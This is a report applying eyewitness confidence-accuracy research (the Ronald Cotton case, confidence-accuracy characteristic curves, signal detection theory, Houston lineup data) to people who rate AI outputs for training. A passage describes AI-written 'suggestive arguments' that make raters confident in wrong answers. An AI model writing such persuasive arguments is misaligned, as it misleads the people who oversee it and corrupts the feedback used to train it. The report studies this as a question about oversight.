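# Confidence and accuracy in eyewitnesses as a model for people who rate AI outputs

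## Why compare a person rating AI outputs with an eyewitness?

Eyewitness identification means recognising, from memory, the person who committed a crime. Since the 1970s, psychologists have staged mock crimes, shown witnesses sets of faces, and recorded whom they pick and how sure they are. People who rate AI outputs make a similar kind of judgement when they decide whether an output is correct or good. Both eyewitnesses and raters can say how confident they are in their decisions, which a jury or an AI developer then acts on.

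A well-known example of misplaced trust in a witness's confidence is the case of Ronald Cotton. In July 1984, a man broke into the apartment of Jennifer Thompson, a 22-year-old college student in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped her. She studied his face during the attack so that she could identify him later. The police circulated a composite sketch she had helped make and received a tip that it resembled Cotton, who worked at a nearby restaurant. Within days, detectives showed her six photographs, including Cotton's, and told her that the rapist might not be among them.

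She took nearly five minutes to make the identification. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, describe a long hesitation that ended with the words "I think this is the guy". Gronlund and Benjamin (2018), in *The new science of eyewitness memory*, report that just before that she said "Yeah. This is the one". According to an account in the magazine The American Prospect, a detective then repeated her "think" back to her as a question, and she answered that it was him. Another asked whether she was sure, and she said she was positive. A minute later she asked how she had done, and a detective told her that she had done great.

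Thompson went from thinking she recognized her attacker to being positive within a single short session. The photographs and her memory of him were the same. In between, policemen had only asked her two questions, and the praise came after that.

Cotton's lawyer recalled in the documentary Frontline's *What Jennifer Saw* (1997) that Thompson wavered between numbers 4 and 5 at a live lineup of seven men, asked to see them again and settled on 5, who was Cotton. Afterwards a detective told her that she had picked the same man both times. By the trial in January 1985 she was certain, and the jury convicted him. At a second trial, in 1987, she sat about fifteen feet from Bobby Poole, the real attacker, and testified that he was not the man. In 1995 DNA testing excluded Cotton and identified Poole, who confessed to both rapes that the police had linked to that night. Cotton had served ten and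 a half years, according to the Innocence Project's *Ronald Cotton*.

Wixted and Wells argue that Thompson's initial hesitation was a warning, and that the legal system's key mistake was to ignore it and rely on the confidence she expressed at trial. People usually tell this story to show instead that eyewitnesses are unreliable.

That reading is plausible, but the evidence for how sure she was at the start is weaker than it looks. The fullest account of the exchange is in a memoir published some 25 years later, and in a PBS interview she remembered being sure when she looked at the photograph. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence*, raise the same difficulty for DNA exonerations in general. Police in the 1980s and 1990s rarely recorded how confident a witness was, so most of what we know about early confidence comes from what witnesses later said about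 it in court.

### The AI rater

In this report, an AI rater is a person, never another model, who judges whether an AI system's output is correct or good. Suppose a developer shows a rater an AI's answer to a question about whether two drugs are safe together, and the rater must accept or reject it. The rater is not a pharmacist and has ten minutes, which is enough time to check a few facts and see whether the reasoning is consistent, but not to check every step. The rater therefore decides on partial evidence, much like a witness who saw a face only briefly.

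The rater may also read an argument for the answer before deciding, if the developer has the system explain why its answer is right. Sometimes the explanation contains evidence, such as a reference that the rater can look up. But a system told to defend a given answer can also write a fluent explanation for a wrong one. A suggestive argument is an AI-written argument produced to persuade whether or not the answer is right. If it makes the rater more confident without adding evidence about whether the answer is right, it affects the rater as the detectives' questions affected Thompson. Eyewitness researchers call this kind of influence contamination.

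### What people do with a rater's confidence

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, which learns to score responses as the raters would, and then uses those scores to train the AI. A common simplification treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, so a label the rater was unsure about counts as much as one the rater never doubted.

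A developer who knew which labels to trust could do better by weighting them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives a general form for the quantity that reward-model training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i \cdot \ell(r_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ is the rater's label for it, $r_\theta$ is the reward model, $\ell$ is the penalty when the model's score disagrees with the label, and $w_i$ is how much the label counts. The proposal bases the weights on consistency, giving less weight to raters who contradict their earlier answers and to items whose labels flip when the wording changes. It does not use stated confidence, but this could easily be added, and something close already exists for labels that models produce. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a small language model to label pairs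 of responses, then trains a larger model on only the 30, 50 or 75 percent of labels in which the small model is most confident. However, the confidence of models may behave quite differently from the confidence of people.

Suppose people produce 100 labels, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a developer gives each confident label three times the weight of a hesitant one. If raters are confident in 60 of the right labels and 5 of the wrong ones, the wrong labels make up 30 of the 230 units of weight, or 13 percent, compared with 20 percent without weighting. Now suppose that suggestive arguments make the raters confident in 18 of the 20 wrong labels and change nothing else. The wrong labels then make up 56 of 256 units, or 22 percent, which is worse than if the developer had ignored confidence.

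Teams can also use raters' confidence to decide which judgements to check. A team that has 1,000 judgements and money for 300 expert reviews will sensibly review the judgements that raters were unsure about. If raters were highly confident in the other 700 and 98 percent of those are right, the team misses 14 errors. If only 80 percent are right, it misses 140.

### The vocabulary of lineups

A *lineup* is a set of faces, live or in photographs, that includes one suspect and several fillers. The American standard is six photographs, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), and British police commonly use nine faces.

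The *suspect* is the person the police think committed the crime, in this case Cotton. A *filler* is someone the police know is innocent who appears beside the suspect. The other woman attacked that night picked a filler, number 4, from the live lineup. Fillers protect innocent suspects because a witness who guesses at random among one suspect and five fillers has a five-in-six chance of picking someone nobody will charge. The detective told Frontline that he built Thompson's set of photographs from six men whose names had all come up in the investigation, so it may not have offered that protection.

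A *target-present* lineup contains the real culprit and a *target-absent* lineup does not. According to The Appeal's *How Witness Identifications Send Innocent People to Prison*, Poole was in neither the photographs nor the live lineup, so both were target-absent and every possible choice was wrong. Police cannot know which kind of lineup they have made, but researchers can, because they stage the crime themselves and deliberately build both kinds.

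A *confidence rating* is a person's statement of how sure they are at a particular moment. It can be a number, such as "90 percent", or a phrase, such as "I think this is the guy". *Initial confidence* is the rating someone gives at the first test, before any outside information about the answer reaches them. In Thompson's case, that means the confidence she expressed before the first detective questioned her word "think".

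The remaining terms come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from noisy evidence. Gronlund and Benjamin introduce it with a test simpler than a lineup, in which the police show each witness a single face. Each witness feels some degree of match between that face and the one they remember. The match is stronger on average when the person shown is guilty. But some witnesses barely saw the culprit and some innocent people look like him, so the ranges for guilty and innocent people overlap, and no degree of match is conclusive.

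*Discriminability*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between those two averages, measured in standard deviations. A witness who watched the culprit for ten minutes in daylight will usually have a higher d′ than one who glimpsed him under a street lamp. The *criterion* is the strength of match that a person requires before saying yes. A witness determined to see somebody punished for the crime sets it low, while one who has just heard a warning about implicating innocent people sets it high. Each confidence level also has a criterion, so "certain" requires a stronger match than "fairly sure".

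Researchers estimate both quantities from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of guilty faces that witnesses accept, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of innocent faces that they accept. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

One group of witnesses might accept 84 percent of guilty faces and 16 percent of innocent ones, while another might accept 50 percent of guilty faces and a little over 2 percent of innocent ones. Both groups have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good at telling the guilty from the innocent. They differ only in the criterion c, which is 0 for the first group and about 1 for the stricter second group.

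The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the suspect is guilty or the AI's answer is correct. If detectives put people in lineups because they resemble a sketch, the base rate falls, and a witness whose memory and caution have not changed will be wrong more often when she picks the suspect. A high base rate can also make a rater look accurate. When an AI system answers 95 percent of questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer without reading it is right 95 percent of the time, even though she does nothing to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones (d′ = 0).

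Discriminability is the right measure for comparing one way of running a lineup with another. According to the National Academies guide, however, it gives no information about the probability that a specific identification is correct, which is what a court needs to know. Developers need the same information about a particular label. Confidence is given for each judgement, so it might indicate how likely that judgement is to be correct. Eyewitness researchers test this by plotting how often suspect identifications are correct at each level of stated confidence, a plot they call a confidence-accuracy characteristic (CAC).

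### Two claims about confidence

Wixted and Wells hold that an adult witness's confidence is a good guide to whether an identification is right when the witness sees a fair lineup for the first time, nobody steers the choice, and someone records that confidence immediately. They hold that confidence after suggestion is a much poorer guide, because praise, leading questions and repeated viewings can raise it without improving the memory.

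American courts have often missed the distinction. In 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they may consider a witness's certainty, but, as Wixted and Wells point out, it did not separate certainty at the identification from certainty at trial. New Jersey's jury instructions tell jurors that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy", without distinguishing well-run identification procedures from poor ones. Berkowitz and colleagues accept that courtroom confidence is a problem and that a hesitant first choice is a warning sign. They disagree with Wixted about how far to trust a confident first choice in a real case, where a witness may have seen the suspect's picture in a newspaper or on Facebook before any official lineup, so the test that police record as the first may not be the first.

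If the claims hold for raters, the confidence a rater states after examining only the answer should track whether the judgement is right, and confidence stated after reading a suggestive argument should track it less well. This is a proposal that still needs testing, and no published study appears to have drawn a confidence-accuracy characteristic for people who rate AI outputs. The evidence for both claims comes from people trying to remember faces. Other experiments have shown AI-written arguments to raters, so they bear on raters directly, but only reasoning connects the two sets of evidence. That reasoning could fail at several points. For instance, a rater can usually reread the answer, whereas Thompson had only her memory of the man to check a photograph against.

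## How is a confidence-accuracy characteristic curve calculated?

The calculation uses data from experiments in which people watch a staged crime, usually on video. About half of them then see a target-present lineup, which includes the culprit. The rest see the same lineup with the culprit's photograph replaced by one of a similar-looking man. Each person picks the suspect, picks a filler or says that the culprit is not there, and then states how confident they are.

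Since the 1970s, researchers have summarised these answers in three ways. Wixted and Wells argue that the same kind of data that once made confidence look nearly useless makes it look very informative when plotted differently.

### From a correlation to a curve

The earliest method was the point-biserial correlation, a correlation in which one variable has only two values. Researchers scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then correlated the scores with the confidence ratings. Studies from the late 1970s mostly found correlations between 0 and .20. In those studies, researchers combined everyone who had seen a lineup, including people who rejected it. In 1995 Sporer and three colleagues pooled 30 experiments and looked separately at "choosers", the witnesses who picked somebody, because only they end up testifying against the person they picked. The average correlation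 for choosers was .41.

A correlation of .41 means that 17 percent (.41 squared) of the variation in accuracy goes along with variation in confidence. In a 2014 court brief, the American Psychological Association cited a correlation of "only 0.41" as a reason for caution. But Juslin, Olsson and Winman had shown in 1996 that this correlation can be low even when confidence is perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration means that witnesses who say they are 60 percent sure are right 60 percent of the time, those who say 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time, and so on. The two invented groups of 100 witnesses below are both perfectly calibrated.

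| Stated confidence | Group A: right answers | Group B: right answers | Share right in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| 50% | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| *Correlation* | *.36* | *.72* | |

A juror who hears that a witness was 90 percent sure should draw the same conclusion whichever group she came from, yet the correlation is twice as high in group B. When calibration is perfect, the correlation is simply

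$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the confidence ratings and $m$ is the share of all answers that are right. Half the answers are right in both groups, so the bottom of the fraction is 0.5 for each. The standard deviation is 0.18 in group A and 0.36 in group B. The whole difference in correlation comes from how widely the witnesses' confidence was spread. An experiment in which everybody watches the same clip for the same few seconds will tend to produce a narrow spread, and therefore a low correlation, however well people can judge their own memories.

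The correlation is also a poor fit for courts, because it suits guessing how confident witnesses were from whether they were right. A juror has to do the reverse and guess from a witness's confidence whether she was right.

Juslin and his colleagues therefore recommended a calibration curve, which shows the share of choosers who were right at each level of confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Brewer and Wells drew one in 2006 from a study in which people watched a video and then tried to identify both a thief and a waiter. The correlations were unimpressive, .32 for the thief and .36 for the waiter. But choosers who were 0 to 20 percent confident were right 26.6 percent of the time, and choosers who were 90 to 100 percent confident were right 84.9 percent of the time. It is hard to call that a weak relationship. (For people who rejected the lineup the curve was much flatter, so the good news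 about confidence applies mainly to witnesses who pick someone.)

The usual formula for a point on the calibration curve is

$$\text{calibration}_c = \frac{G_c}{G_c + F_c}$$

where $G_c$ is the number of witnesses who picked the guilty suspect with confidence $c$, and $F_c$ is the number who picked anybody at all from a target-absent lineup with that confidence. Some researchers also count filler choices from target-present lineups as errors, which usually makes little difference.

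### Leaving out the fillers

By this measure, the most confident witnesses were right 85 percent of the time despite stating at least 90 percent confidence, so several researchers concluded that they were overconfident. That conclusion is fair from the witness's point of view, because picking a filler is a mistake she should have allowed for when she stated her confidence. But fillers aren't prosecuted, so these mistakes never reach a jury.

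Courts face a narrower question. Given that the witness picked the *suspect*, and with this much confidence, how likely is it that he is guilty? In 2015 Mickes, in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis and Confidence-Accuracy Characteristic Analysis*, gave the name CAC to the plot that answers it. Each point on the plot is

$$\text{CAC}_c = \frac{G_c}{G_c + I_c}$$

where $I_c$ is the number of witnesses who picked an innocent suspect with confidence $c$. Filler choices appear nowhere in the formula.

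Most older studies published only a calibration curve, but a little arithmetic converts one into the other. Take the 84.9 percent from Brewer and Wells. For every 15.1 wrong choices there were 84.9 right ones, which makes the odds 84.9 / 15.1, or 5.62 right choices for each wrong one. Suppose that the lineup had six faces and that a mistaken witness was equally likely to land on any of them. Then only one wrong choice in six fell on the suspect, and the other five fell on fillers. So for every 5.62 guilty suspects that witnesses picked, they picked one-sixth of an innocent one:

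$$\frac{5.62}{5.62 + \tfrac{1}{6}} \approx 0.97$$

With eight faces the answer is 98 percent. The figure for the least confident choosers rises even more, from 26.6 percent to 69 percent in a six-person lineup. It rises only because five-sixths of their errors fall on fillers, whom the police already know to be innocent, and the conversion does not count those errors. Wixted and Wells used this conversion for most of the studies they reviewed. Where the raw data were missing, they used software to read the calibration figures off published graphs. The conversion is exact only if the calibration figure leaves out filler choices from target-present lineups.

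Switching from calibration to a CAC curve can reverse a study's conclusion. One influential study of children aged 10 to 14 found poor calibration and concluded that a child's confidence was no useful guide to a suspect's guilt. That view appeared in a textbook that superior courts across Australia and New Zealand have cited. Winsor, Flowe and colleagues (2021), in *Child Witness Expressions of Certainty Are Informative*, replotted the study's data as a CAC curve and found a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy.

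They also describe the CAC for a plain memory test, where people see one item at a time and say whether they have seen it before. This test has no fillers, so the CAC is the share of "yes" answers that are right at each level of confidence, with no division by six. A rater who accepts or rejects a single AI answer is doing the same kind of task, so they should not be expected to match a lineup figure like 97 percent.

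### Who counts as an innocent suspect?

Counting the guilty suspects is easy. Counting the innocent ones is harder, because in a staged crime nobody actually suspects the innocent man.

Researchers can designate one face in advance as the innocent suspect, normally the man whose photograph replaced the culprit's, and count how many witnesses pick him. Witnesses will look less accurate than they would in a typical fair lineup if he resembles the culprit more than the other fillers do, and more accurate if he resembles the culprit less. Some researchers have deliberately designated the filler who most resembled the culprit. Wixted and Wells analyse those studies separately as unfair lineups, since a suspect in a fair lineup should not stand out.

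The alternative, called the nominal size correction, is to count every choice from the target-absent lineups and divide by the number of faces, as in the conversion above. This averages out differences in how often witnesses pick each face, but it assumes that the lineup is perfectly fair. In a six-person lineup, the estimated rate at which witnesses pick the innocent suspect can never exceed one in six, even if every witness picks somebody. The rate in real lineups may be higher because, as *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions* points out, police often take the suspect's picture from a mugshot or social media and the fillers' pictures from a database, so the suspect's may look different from the rest.

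Dividing by lineup size can make bigger lineups look safer even when witnesses make more mistakes with them. *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, which presents a collection of crime videos and mugshots, used this correction to estimate how often witnesses would pick an innocent suspect from lineups of 6, 9 and 12 people. The estimates were 4.9, 4.3 and 3.4 percent, though the difference was not statistically significant. Multiplying by the lineup size shows that witnesses wrongly picked somebody about 29, 39 and 41 percent of the time. The estimated risk fell only because lineup size grew faster than the error rate.

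A third option, the effective size correction, divides by the number of *plausible* faces. If the culprit was a young blond man and three of the six people in the lineup are middle-aged and dark, a mistaken witness is effectively choosing among the other three. In *Estimation of eyewitness error rates in fair and biased lineups* (2023), biased lineups looked no more dangerous than fair ones after dividing by the nominal size (everyone in the lineup), but the bias showed up with the effective size correction.

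An experiment by Mickes shows how much the choice can matter. Students counted four faces, each shown on a screen for three seconds, without knowing that one was the "perpetrator". After ten minutes of Tetris, some of them looked through a six-person lineup for a face they had seen. Of the 99 students whose lineup contained the perpetrator, 43 picked him with 90 to 100 percent confidence. Of the 139 whose lineup did not, 10 picked someone with that much confidence. Because the groups differ in size, the calculation has to use the rates, 43.4 percent and 7.2 percent, instead of the counts.

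| Correction | Estimated rate of innocent-suspect choices | Accuracy at 90–100% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None: every face counts as a suspect | 7.2% | 86% |
| Effective size, if only three faces were plausible | 2.4% | 95% |
| Nominal size: divide by six | 1.2% | 97% |

*Reflector variables in augmented reality lineups* applies all three corrections to one set of data, which seems the most honest practice when nobody knows how fair the lineups were. In Mickes's experiment, 97 percent is probably the right figure, because a computer drew the perpetrator and the fillers at random from the same pool of photographs for each student, so no face would have stood out on average.

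Ten errors are not many for an estimate, so researchers often merge neighbouring confidence levels to get more. Mickes merged everything from 0 to 60 percent into one group in some of her plots. Wixted and Wells combined ratings of 6 and 7 in another study they analysed, because only 5 percent of witnesses had used 7, the top rating. Merging makes the curve steadier, but it can also mix people who were certain with people who were only quite sure, so a reader comparing two curves needs to check that the groups match.

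### Chance and the base rate

Witnesses who guess from a lineup will usually score 50 percent on a CAC. If 1,000 witnesses each pick a face at random from a six-person target-present lineup, and another 1,000 do the same with target-absent lineups, about 167 in each group will pick the suspect, who is guilty in the first group and innocent in the second. Half of the suspects they pick are guilty because half of the lineups contained a guilty suspect. More generally, chance accuracy equals the base rate. In one older experiment that Wixted and Wells replotted, about 67 percent of the lineups contained the culprit, so guessing would have scored about 67 percent.

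At the low end of a CAC, accuracy therefore should not match the confidence that witnesses state. Witnesses who state 10 percent confidence and are right 60 percent of the time may be doing little better than guessing. For the same reason, the confidence scale does not have to run from 0 to 100. Clearly ordered labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" also work, which is useful because few police departments ask for a percentage.

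It also means that a CAC from a laboratory applies directly only where the base rate is the same. For any other base rate $p$, Bayes's theorem gives the probability that the suspect is guilty:

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{picked}, c) = \frac{h_c \, p}{h_c \, p + f_c \,(1-p)}$$

Here $h_c$ is the rate at which witnesses with confidence $c$ pick a guilty suspect, and $f_c$ is the rate at which they pick an innocent one. In an example from Wixted and Wells, $h_c$ was 72.3 percent and $f_c$ was 10.6 percent for witnesses with moderate confidence. If half of all suspects are guilty, a suspect one of these witnesses picks has an 87 percent chance of being guilty. That chance rises to 96.5 percent if 80 percent of suspects are guilty, and falls to 74.5 percent if 30 percent are.

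A quick way to adjust a CAC from a 50 percent base rate to a base rate of $p$ is to convert its accuracy to odds and multiply by $p/(1-p)$. The 97 percent from the earlier conversion corresponds to odds of about 34 to 1. If one suspect in ten were guilty, the odds would fall by a factor of nine to 3.7 to 1, and the same confident witnesses would be right about 79 percent of the time.

Nobody knows how low the base rate of guilty suspects goes. In a national survey, more than a third of American investigators thought they needed no evidence before putting someone in a lineup. Researchers examined the records of 306 lineups in Northern California in which a witness had identified someone, and found no prior evidence against the suspect in 40 percent of cases and only minimal evidence in another 30 percent. One estimate of the base rate for the Houston police, which depends on a statistical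 model, is 35 percent. Confidence is also most informative when the base rate is low. In the data that Wixted and Wells use, high-confidence and low-confidence choices differ in accuracy by 22 percentage points when 35 percent of suspects are guilty and by 2 points when 90 percent are.

Researchers therefore have to put two settings on the same base rate before comparing them. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* adjusts its laboratory data to a 50 percent base rate and compares them with estimates for real police lineups at the same base rate. The adjustment assumes that $h_c$ and $f_c$ stay the same when the base rate changes. That seems safe enough for a witness who sees one lineup in her life, but it is less safe for someone who judges hundreds of answers from one AI system, notices that nearly all of them are right, and stops checking carefully.

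### What ROC curves and meta-d′ miss

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve uses the same answers as a CAC to measure discriminability. An example from Wixted and Wells, based on signal detection theory, shows the difference between the two methods with three levels of confidence. The table shows how often each level occurs when the suspect is guilty and when he is innocent, and how each method uses those rates.

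| Confidence | Picks a guilty suspect | Picks an innocent suspect | CAC at a 50% base rate | Point on the ROC curve (innocent, guilty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 37% | 2% | 95% | 2%, 37% |
| Medium | 13% | 4% | 76% | 6%, 50% |
| Low | 13% | 9% | 59% | 15%, 63% |

Researchers calculate the CAC separately for each row, but for the ROC curve they add the rows up from the top. The ROC curve's second point therefore covers everyone with at least medium confidence, and its third covers everyone who made a choice. The further the ROC curve bends towards the top left corner, the better the witnesses can tell the guilty from the innocent, and researchers measure this by the area under the curve.

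The two methods can lead to different conclusions about whether a condition matters. In a 2013 experiment by Palmer and colleagues, which Mickes reanalysed, a research assistant stopped passers-by while a second assistant stood in view for either 5 or 90 seconds. The area under the relevant part of the ROC curve was larger for the 90-second group (.128 against .098, a difference on the edge of statistical significance). They remembered the face better, as expected. On the CAC, however, highly confident choices were about equally accurate in both groups. The 5-second group claimed high confidence less often, apparently because they realised that their memory was poor.

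Winsor and colleagues explain this with a model in which people spread out their criteria when their memory is worse. People then require a stronger match to say "certain" and accept a weaker one for a hesitant choice, which keeps accuracy at each level of confidence roughly constant. On this account, adults learn to do this from a lifetime of finding out when their memory was wrong.

Mickes argues that the ROC curve still matters more for people who write police procedure. If two ways of running a lineup are equally accurate at high confidence, but one gets 300 highly confident choices out of 1,000 witnesses and the other gets 150, a police chief should prefer the first. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* describes ROC analysis as both controversial and influential in eyewitness research, although psychologists in other fields have used it for decades.

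Meta-d′ is a related measure from the study of metacognition, people's knowledge of their own minds. It measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, in the same units as d′. Like the ROC curve, it depends on the *order* of the confidence levels, not their names. Suppose the scale in the table has a fourth level, "certain", which nobody has used, and every witness then moves up one level without changing whom they pick. "High" now holds the people who used to say "medium", so its accuracy falls from 95 to 76 percent. The accuracy of "medium" falls from 76 to 59 percent. The ROC curve still passes through the same three points, and meta-d′ stays the same. So does the older point-biserial correlation, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves a correlation unchanged. Anyone who had learned to trust "high" would now be wrong between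 four and five times as often, and only a plot of accuracy against stated confidence would show it.

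## How accurate are confident identifications from a well-run first lineup?

In experiments with a well-run first lineup, witnesses who picked the suspect and said they were at least 90 percent sure were right about 97 percent of the time. Well-run here means what Wixted and Wells call "pristine": the lineup follows five rules from a 1998 white paper that Wells and five other psychologists wrote for the American Psychology-Law Society.

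1. The lineup contains only one suspect. If every face belongs to a suspect, a witness who guesses will always implicate somebody, as in a multiple-choice test with no wrong answers. Wixted and Wells say that the photographs Thompson saw were a set of this kind.
2. The suspect does not stand out. Someone who has only read the witness's description of the culprit should do no better than chance at picking out the suspect. If the police found the suspect through a sketch, as they found Cotton, the fillers have to resemble the sketch too.
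3. The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup. Without the warning, a witness may think that picking nobody is a failure.
4. The officer running the lineup does not know which face is the suspect's. Because the witness does not know either, this is called double-blind administration. An officer who knows can give the answer away without meaning to. Police can also shuffle the photographs in folders, so that the officer can't see which one the witness is looking at.
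5. The officer asks how confident the witness is as soon as she chooses.

If the suspect does not stand out and nobody has steered the witness, as the rules require, she has little reason to feel certain about him except that he matches her memory. The claim applies only to the first lineup in which she sees him, because by the second she may recognise him from the first.

### The laboratory evidence

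Wixted and Wells found 20 studies in which adults saw a lineup designed to be fair and rated their confidence within five minutes of choosing. They redrew the results as CACs. Fifteen of the studies had used the same confidence scale, from 0 to 100, so Wixted and Wells could average those results.

| Stated confidence | Average accuracy of suspect identifications | Range across the 15 experiments |
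|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 63.7% | 37.5–83.3% |
| 90–100% | 97.1% | 94.2–99.7% |

Accuracy varied widely across the experiments for hesitant witnesses but hardly at all for confident ones. In every experiment, the most confident witnesses were right at least 94 percent of the time.

Wixted and Wells also went back to the 30 older experiments that Sporer and his colleagues had pooled in 1995, which had helped persuade courts that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Raw data survived for only three of them. In those three, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged only .37, but on a CAC the least confident witnesses were right 61.4 percent of the time and the most confident 97.0 percent.

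Most of the 15 experiments did not report how often witnesses picked each face, so Wixted and Wells had to use the nominal size correction, which assumes that the lineups were fair. Highly confident witnesses can be less than 97 percent accurate even when lineups are fair. They were right only about 86 percent of the time when Colloff, Wade and Strange showed people fair lineups in 2016, and Wixted and Wells found no obvious reason for the difference.

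As in the study by Brewer and Wells, confidence is a much poorer guide to accuracy when witnesses reject the lineup, though it is still somewhat informative. In one dataset that Wixted and Wells analysed, a confident rejection was stronger evidence of the suspect's innocence than a hesitant one, but weaker evidence of innocence than a confident identification was of guilt.

### How do you check real witnesses when nobody knows who is guilty?

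People in these experiments know that the crime is staged and that nobody will go to prison. Real witnesses are under more pressure, but researchers who study them don't know which suspects are guilty, so they can't draw a CAC directly.

Fillers offer a way around this problem. Witnesses who guess from a fair six-person lineup will pick a filler five times as often as the suspect. If witnesses pick the suspect much more often than guessing would produce, many of them must be recognising him.

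Klobuchar, Steblay and Caligiuri did a pilot study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, with 206 witnesses and with lineups run by officers who did not know who the suspect was. When the suspect was a stranger, witnesses made 26 identifications that were both fast and completely certain. Of these, 25 were of the suspect, compared with about 4 expected from guessing. About 60 percent of less certain identifications were of the suspect.

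The larger study, *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups* (Wixted, Mickes and colleagues, 2016), analysed 348 double-blind photo lineups run by the Robbery Division of the Houston Police Department in 2013. In each lineup, the suspect was a stranger to the witness. To check that the lineups were fair, the researchers gave written descriptions of the culprits to 49 people who had not seen the crimes and asked them to pick the suspects out of 30 of the lineups. They picked the suspect 18 percent of the time, against the 17 percent expected from chance.

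Real witnesses picked the suspect 114 times and a filler 104 times. This looks bad, since nearly half of the people they picked were certainly innocent. But the fillers also show how much guessing went on. The simplest model in the paper assumes that a witness either recognises the culprit or does not, and that some of those who don't recognise him guess at random. The 104 filler choices then imply about 104 / 5, or 21, lucky guesses that landed on a suspect. The other 93 suspect choices came from recognition. In symbols, the share of witnesses who recognise the culprit when he is present is

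$$p = \frac{S - F/5}{n}$$

where $S$ is the number of times witnesses picked a suspect, $F$ is the number of times they picked a filler, and $n$ is the number of lineups that contained the culprit. If half of the 348 did, $n$ is 174 and $p$ is 54 percent.

The 21 lucky guesses include both guilty and innocent suspects. Every witness could have been guessing when the culprit was absent, but only the 46 percent who failed to recognise him could have been guessing when he was present. So about 14 of the lucky guesses were of innocent men and 7 were of guilty ones. That leaves 100 guilty suspects out of 114, or 88 percent.

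The same calculation works for each level of confidence. Witnesses in Houston had three to choose from.

| Confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Estimated accuracy if 50% of suspects are guilty | Estimated accuracy if 35% are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 97% | 96% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 87% | 84% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 64% | 53% |

The 50 percent column is the paper's estimate. The last column repeats the calculation with the 35 percent base rate that a more elaborate model gives for Houston. The top row barely changes because confident witnesses picked very few fillers, which suggests that few of their identifications were guesses.

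This simple model has as many unknowns as there are numbers to explain, so it will fit almost any data, and a good fit is no evidence that it is right. Wixted and colleagues therefore also fitted a signal detection model, which has fewer unknowns. Its estimates of accuracy were about 97 percent for high-confidence identifications and about 50 percent for low-confidence ones.

Officers had also noted whether they had independent evidence against each suspect. They had it for 97 of the 114 suspects whom witnesses picked, and for 67 of the 130 suspects in lineups where the witness picked nobody. The officers judged for themselves whether they had such evidence, but their judgement did not depend on any model of memory.

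### Do the laboratory and the police lineups agree?

In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (2025), Wixted and Mickes tested the signal detection model on data from an online experiment with 6,230 people by Ayala, Smith and Wells. The experiment happened to resemble the Houston study closely, except that the researchers knew which lineups contained the culprit. Wixted and Mickes used the model, without that information, to estimate the share of lineups that contained the culprit. The estimate was 45 percent for lineups that showed all the faces at once, where the true figure was 50 percent, and 60 percent for lineups that showed one face at a time, where the true figure was 61 percent. With the same base rate applied to both, accuracy at high confidence was about 97 percent in the experiment and in the Houston estimates.

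Some critics doubt that the Houston lineups were fair. A witness might have seen the suspect's picture on social media, or the police might have picked him because he resembled a photograph they had published. A lineup could have either problem and still pass the test with written descriptions. If innocent suspects look more familiar than fillers for any such reason, mistaken witnesses will choose them more than one time in six, and the calculation above will count the extra errors as recognition.

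Wixted and Mickes replied by adding a parameter to the model for how much better innocent suspects matched witnesses' memories than fillers did. They first confirmed that the model could detect such a bias in simulated data. When they applied it to the Houston data, the best estimate was no bias, and the estimated base rate stayed at 35 percent. This is only partly reassuring, because the simulated witnesses behaved exactly as the model assumes, which real witnesses may not, and 348 lineups is not many for estimating both the bias and the base rate.

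### Why a bad view need not spoil confidence

Most people expect a witness who saw the culprit from far away, or for a few seconds, to be less trustworthy even when she is certain. In 1980 Deffenbacher named a version of this idea the "optimality hypothesis", which holds that the relation between confidence and accuracy weakens as conditions get worse. American courts have taken up the general idea, and New Jersey tells jurors to consider distance, lighting and stress.

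Semmler, Dunn and colleagues (2018) disagree in *The role of estimator variables in eyewitness identification*. ("Estimator variables" are conditions the police cannot control, such as distance.) They accept that a bad view lowers d′, but argue that high-confidence identifications stay about as reliable, because witnesses who had a bad view set a higher standard for saying they are certain.

On their account, a witness does not go by the raw strength of the match between a face and her memory. She goes by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a guilty face than an innocent one would produce a match that strong. Suppose that match strengths for innocent faces follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that those for guilty faces follow the same curve shifted up by d′. The likelihood ratio for a match of strength $x$ is then

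$$\frac{f(x \mid \text{guilty})}{f(x \mid \text{innocent})} = e^{\,d'x \,-\, d'^2/2}$$

Now suppose that a witness says "certain" only if this ratio is at least 19 to 1, which means a 95 percent chance of guilt when half of all suspects are guilty. Setting the ratio to 19 and solving for $x$ gives the weakest match that will satisfy her:

$$x = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln 19}{d'}$$

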